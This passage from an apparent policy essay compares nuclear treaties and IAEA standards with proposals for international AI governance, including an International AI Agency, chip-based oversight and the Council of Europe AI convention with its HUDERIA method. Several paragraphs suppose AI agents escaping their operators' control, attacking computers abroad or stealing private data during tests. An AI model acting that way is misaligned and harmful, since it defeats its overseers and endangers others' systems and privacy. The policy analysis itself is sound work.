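The London convention of 1972 gave the IAEA even more direct power. It banned the dumping of high-level radioactive waste at sea and left the agency to define such waste. The agency issued a provisional definition in 1974 and revised it in 1978 and 1985, according to Watanabe. Each revision could change what ships were allowed to dump, with no new vote on the treaty. Governments later banned the dumping of nearly all radioactive waste. A treaty on AI could similarly forbid the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities and leave the Network to define the tests,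 though governments would have to trust the Network much more than they do now.

### Does AI have the same conditions?

The transport rules depended on an agreed way to measure radiation, so laboratories in different countries can get nearly the same reading from the same package. AI tests are less consistent, and two evaluators can get quite different scores for the same model because one wrote better prompts. The Network has begun to narrow such differences with its advice on running tests, but it has not agreed on what score would be dangerous. Until it does, governments have no AI limit to copy that is comparable to the 2-millisievert limit for packages.

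An accident-reporting treaty needs much less. The 1986 treaty relied on an undefined phrase, "radiological safety significance", and a list of facts to report. An AI version could require a government to tell others when an agent in its territory escapes its operator's control and may attack computers abroad. It could borrow much from the October practices of NIST, NSA and CISA. But those three agencies are all American, whereas the group that produced the 1985 guidelines included both the United States and the Soviet Union.

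Before the 1994 convention, most countries with nuclear reactors already had national regulators that licensed them, so the treaty mainly required governments to report on work they were already doing. The EU and China could file similar reports on AI. Britain and the United States have no regulator for frontier AI and would have much less to report. A treaty could require them to create regulators, but each government would then have to win a domestic debate that it has so far avoided.

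Compliance with international rules would be easier to monitor in AI than in nuclear technology because fewer companies are involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that the rules could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the largest. He also points out that each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three. But most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a few governments could make a treaty pointless by staying out, and China is not a member of the Network.

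After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, several foreign governments told parents to stop giving their children fresh milk. The nearest AI equivalent, the July attack on Hugging Face, involved two companies based in the United States, and no foreign government had to issue a comparable warning. The response so far has also been mostly American.

A treaty should be easier to justify for AI than for nuclear power because AI crosses borders, as ships and aircraft do, while a reactor stays in one place. An AI model serves customers in a hundred countries on the day of its release, and an agent that escapes can reach any computer on the internet.

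### Proposals for an AI agency

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Such proposals often conflate the agency's safety standards, which are advice, with its safeguards. People who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have the safeguards in mind. These are inspections to check that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons, and they bind nearly every country through the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreements made under it.

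Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that could grow out of the AI institutes' Network in stages. The institutes would first run their own tests of frontier models and develop the Network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, monitor whether countries followed them, and try out inspections of data centres. A separate treaty would bar countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI.

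The main weakness in the IAEA's Statute is that the threat to withdraw the agency's help works only on countries that need it, and the most advanced ones don't. Belfield's plan would fix this because nearly every country needs imported chips to train a frontier model. The important exception may be China, which is building its own chip industry and whose best open models are only months behind the American ones. Belfield concedes that his plan would lose much of its appeal if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing power or across many sites.

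In a 2024 article in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, Seokki Cha instead takes the IAEA's nuclear safety rules as a model for international AI regulation. This approach is less ambitious than inspecting data centres and fits better with what the institutes already do. It would also have the same limits as the IAEA standards, which have become binding only where some other body had the power to enforce them.

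Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. One difficulty is that inspectors can weigh uranium, while AI is a broad collection of software with no comparable material to count. Belfield answers that advanced chips are physical, scarce and easy to count. Counting them works well for overseeing training, because a company needs a great many chips in one place for months. But it is poorly suited to safety after training, when the model is a file that somebody can copy in hours, and a chip count doesn't show whether the model will help a user make a virus.

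Slowness is a more serious problem for an agency that writes safety standards. After the four-year revision of the transport rules, all the codes and national laws may take several more years to catch up, and frontier models change much faster than that. The 1994 convention offers a partial solution, because it puts slow-changing principles in the treaty and leaves the methods to guidance. The drawback, as Fukushima showed, is that a government can meet the principles on paper without following them in practice.

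### The Council of Europe's convention and HUDERIA

The closest thing to such an arrangement for AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the treaty in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The first signatories included the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, and Canada and Japan signed later. Signing commits a government to very little until it ratifies. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it did not have them by the end of 2025.

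Article 16 requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The committee that negotiated the treaty adopted a method, HUDERIA, separately in November 2024. An organisation using HUDERIA analyses the context in which it will use a system, consults the people affected, assesses how severe and likely the harms are, and draws up a plan to reduce them. Governments may use HUDERIA, adapt it or ignore it without breaching the convention.

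The AI treaty relates to HUDERIA much as the 1994 convention relates to the IAEA's standards. Parties to the treaty must report on what they have done within two years of joining and regularly after that, and they will meet to discuss how it is working. If they start using HUDERIA as a benchmark at those meetings, as nuclear regulators did with the IAEA's standards in 2002, a government with a weaker method will be expected to justify it. The treaty itself imposes no fines, and no international court will hear complaints under it.

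The treaty's duties apply fully only to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can either apply the same duties or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments can exempt activities that protect national security.

The convention also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that broke out of a test and stole private data would arguably meet that condition, so a party might have to show how it guards against such escapes. HUDERIA would help the party consider whose privacy was at risk, but contains no test of whether an agent can escape. A government would have to get such a test from the AI institutes, whose documents the convention doesn't mention.
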